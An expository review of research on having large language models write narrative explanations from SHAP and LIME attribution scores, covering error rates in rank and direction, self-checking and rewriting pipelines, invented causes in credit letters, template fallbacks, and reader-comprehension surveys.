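Many participants in those experiments struggled to interpret SHAP charts, and a bare list of reasons leaves out the direction and size of each feature's contribution. A language model can turn the same scores into a readable paragraph. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a person's data and SHAP values and asked for a plausible, fluent story about why a model had made its prediction. In their loan example, GPT-4 wrote that a refused applicant lived in "their own house", although the data listed the housing as rented.

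*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) calls these explanations narratives because they connect features to the outcome by cause and effect, whereas a description only restates the scores in prose. Both can contradict the scores, but a narrative can also add causes that the scores don't contain.

### From a table of scores to a paragraph

He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, use a typical procedure.

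1. Software calculates the SHAP values for one prediction and keeps the four largest, ignoring sign.
2. The prompt lists each feature's score, its value for this person, its average value and a short description. It also gives the predicted probability and explains what SHAP values are.
3. The language model writes a paragraph of at most ten sentences.
4. In a separate step, a language model reads the paragraph and extracts the rank, direction and value it gives for each feature. An ordinary program compares these with the table.
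5. If anything differs, the language model receives a list of the errors and rewrites the paragraph.

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) proposed the check in *How good is my story?*. They tested it on 60 texts generated from tables with shuffled scores, and it flagged all 60. It also wrongly flagged one of 53 correct texts.

*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) has the language model imitate a few texts that the developer has written in the desired style. GPT-4o then grades each explanation for accuracy, completeness and fluency, while a word count determines the grade for conciseness. If the grades are too low, the user can see the usual chart instead. At first, GPT-4o regularly missed errors in the direction of a feature's effect when the text gave the feature's value correctly. For example, a text could have passed if it quoted an applicant's card balance correctly but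 wrongly said that the balance helped her. Zytek and colleagues added an instruction to look for this error.

### How often the text contradicts the scores

He and Martens had five language models write explanations of 100 cases from data on exam results, football awards, German credit, diabetes and strokes. The table shows how well the models' first drafts matched the attribution scores. Each percentage covers 400 features, four per text.

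| Language model | Correct rank | Correct direction | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 98.0% | 96.8% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 98.0% | 98.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.5% | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 77.0% | 92.8% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.3% | 92.0% | 99.3% |

GPT-5 got the direction wrong eight times, an error rate of 2%. If each error was in a different text, eight people in 100 would read that something counted against them when it had helped, or the reverse. The rank figures overstate the problem, because swapping two features counts as two errors. Each language model read its own drafts in the checking step, so some of the errors may be misreadings of correct texts. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

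People make such mistakes too. Ichmoukhamedov's research team wrote 60 texts from similar tables, and seven contained errors or wording too vague to show a feature's rank or direction. The team gave the right direction about 97% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the two studies used different cases.

Rewriting removes many errors. He and Martens started with 100 drafts from an older DeepSeek model, deliberately using the worst of four runs, in which 31 drafts had at least one error. After two rewrites by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the check flagged only three texts. When the procedure also included suggestions for smoother prose, the check flagged 25 to 28. One suggestion was to group all the favourable factors together, which reads better but means the factors no longer appear in order of importance.

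When the older DeepSeek model wrote about eight features instead of four, the share of correct ranks in its drafts fell from 85–91% to 66–78%, depending on which language model checked them. The share of correct directions hardly changed.

Errors in the order of features may come mostly from writing prose. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) tested language models on explaining credit models, with strict rules for the output format. When the prompt included the attribution scores, every output in the required format kept the features in the right order. Without the scores, the language models' rankings only partly matched those calculated from the credit models.

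### When the scores contradict common sense

Language models make more errors when the scores are surprising. In one of He and Martens's cases, a lack of family support raised a student's predicted chance of passing, but the text described it as a disadvantage. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested this by reversing the order and signs of the scores before giving them to four language models, so that scoring goals, for example, appeared to make a football award less likely. The models gave the original sign for between 15% and 31% of the reversed scores, whereas they got fewer than 4% of the signs wrong with genuine scores.

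These were 2024 models, and newer ones may follow the table more closely. Still, this kind of error is particularly harmful because surprising scores may reveal a fault in the model. McBurnett and colleagues' unconstrained network gave people better credit scores for owing more in overdue payments. A language model might reverse that direction in its explanation, and the resulting letter would sound sensible but hide the fault.

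In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) describe a similar failure on credit data. Their credit model estimated a 94% risk of default for an applicant with an income of $92,000 who wanted to borrow the same amount. The loan amount had by far the largest attribution score, but the explanation written by the language model left it out. Instead, the explanation listed the applicant's age, income and plan to fund a venture as raising the risk, although all three had lowered it. The researchers audited only this case, and their language model was very small, with 2.7 billion parameters, so the result doesn't indicate how often larger models fail.

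### Causes that the scores do not contain

An explanation can match the scores perfectly and still give a false cause. The invented applicant's card balance has an attribution of +0.25, the sixth-largest of her eight scores. Suppose her balance is £4,200 and a language model writes, "Your card balance of £4,200 was the sixth-largest factor and raised your estimated risk, because you overspent."

| Part of the sentence | What the check compares it with | Result |
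|---|---|---|
| "Your card balance" | The features in the table | Correct |
| "of £4,200" | Her data | Correct |
| "was the sixth-largest factor" | The order of the scores | Correct |
| "raised your estimated risk" | The plus sign of +0.25 | Correct |
| "because you overspent" | Nothing | Not checked |

The +0.25 means only that her balance raised the estimate compared with the average applicant. She may have paid for dental treatment or a house move, or she may pay off the card in full each month shortly after the lender's data record the balance. The credit model has no feature for overspending. If she believes the letter, she may cut back on ordinary spending when the real cause was a single bill. In the US, the lender would also be stating a reason it hadn't considered.

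Developers sometimes ask for such additions. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues prompt the language model to suggest why each feature could have had its effect, and He and Martens based their own prompt on this one. In one text that He and Martens present as a clear improvement, a football team's 22 fouls count against it, "likely reflecting poor discipline", although the data contain nothing about discipline.

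Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to detect unreasonable causes automatically with perplexity, which measures how improbable a piece of text is according to a language model. When they altered 47 stated causes to make them less reasonable, perplexity rose for 42. But it didn't rise consistently when language models wrote the causes to fit reversed scores. He and Martens also found perplexity uninformative and dropped it. It probably wouldn't help with the invented applicant's letter, because "you overspent" is an ordinary explanation for a high card balance.

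### Templates and free text

A fixed template avoids invented causes because a person writes the wording in advance and software fills in only the names and numbers. For example, a lender could use "Your [feature] of [value] raised your estimated risk compared with the average applicant." A person can check that sentence once, and if the software works, it will always match the sign of the attribution score. But four such sentences in a row read like a form. They also can't easily explain that the age of the hypothetical applicant's oldest account counted against her while the average age of her accounts counted in her favour, unless someone has written a template for that combination.

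Pratama and Tseng recommend using a template as a fallback. Their software would check that each feature named in the text was among those supplied, that its direction was right, and that the text mentioned the largest driver. If a text failed any check, the applicant would receive the template instead. The checks would have stopped their faulty text but not "because you overspent", which passes all three.

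For letters about credit decisions, it seems safer to use standard sentences that a language model has drafted and a person has approved. Upstart described a plan of this kind, with one message for each cluster of features. The lender gets more readable wording without checking a new paragraph for every applicant, although software still has to choose the right sentence. Free text is more useful for a data scientist who can compare it with the scores.

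### Accurate prose about inaccurate scores

He and Martens call a text faithful if it matches the SHAP table. Such a text is faithful to the model only if the SHAP scores are, which Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues explicitly assume. The judging rubric in *From XAI to Stories* (2026) similarly measures accuracy only against the information provided. A text could therefore get full marks for reporting the four drivers chosen by LIME in FinRegLab's 2023 study, even though those drivers were little better than a random choice.

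Pratama and Tseng averaged SHAP and LIME scores and passed the largest averages to the language model. In overall rankings based on 100 applications for SHAP and 50 for LIME, the two methods shared eight of their ten most important features, but the feature that LIME ranked first was only eleventh in SHAP's ranking. Pratama and Tseng conclude that averaging two such rankings produces an artefact of the calculation, not a consensus. A language model could therefore report the averaged ranking accurately and still describe a result that neither method had found.

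Scores that are faithful to the model can also leave out part of the decision. In the same data, the lender gave each loan a grade that partly depended on whether the applicant had defaulted before. The model relied heavily on the grade, so the separate record of previous defaults ranked sixteenth of 17 features. Pratama and Tseng point out that a letter based on these scores wouldn't mention previous defaults, even though they influenced the outcome through the grade.

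A language model can also make a decision itself and then state its reasons, but then there is no table of scores to check them against. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that the model generates these reasons by the same process as its answer, without access to information about that process. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) nevertheless reports that these reasons help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs.

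### What readers preferred and understood

Martens and colleagues surveyed 66 members of the general public, who found GPT-4's stories convincing in 93% of cases, and 36 data scientists, who found them convincing in 78%. Only 39% of the data scientists said the stories made them more confident in their own understanding, but 92% thought the stories would do this for a general audience. Five objected that the stories contained assumptions that weren't necessarily correct, and one described this as "postulating beyond the facts".

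A story can be convincing even if it is written without any information about the model. In another of their surveys, 82 people explained in their own words why an image classifier had made a mistake, then read GPT-4's explanation. If GPT-4 had been told which part of the picture changed the classification when blurred, people found its explanation at least as convincing as their own 75% of the time. If it hadn't been told, the figure was still 67%.

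Martens and colleagues also tested understanding by asking 68 people about a model's credit decisions. Each person answered four questions using stories and the same four using SHAP charts.

| Task | Correct with stories | Correct with charts |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary | 84% | 34% |
| Predict the effect of changing two features | 65% | 49% |
| Choose the statement that matches the explanation | 68% | 62% |
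| Make the same credit decision as the model | 44% | 44% |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. The first is large, but the prompt had told GPT-4 to end each story with a summary, which made choosing a one-sentence summary much easier. The second is better evidence of understanding, since people had to apply the explanation to a changed case. But each question was about a different applicant, so the cases explained by stories may have been easier. The stories were also compared only with charts, so the results don't show whether a generated story works better than a few plain sentences from a template.
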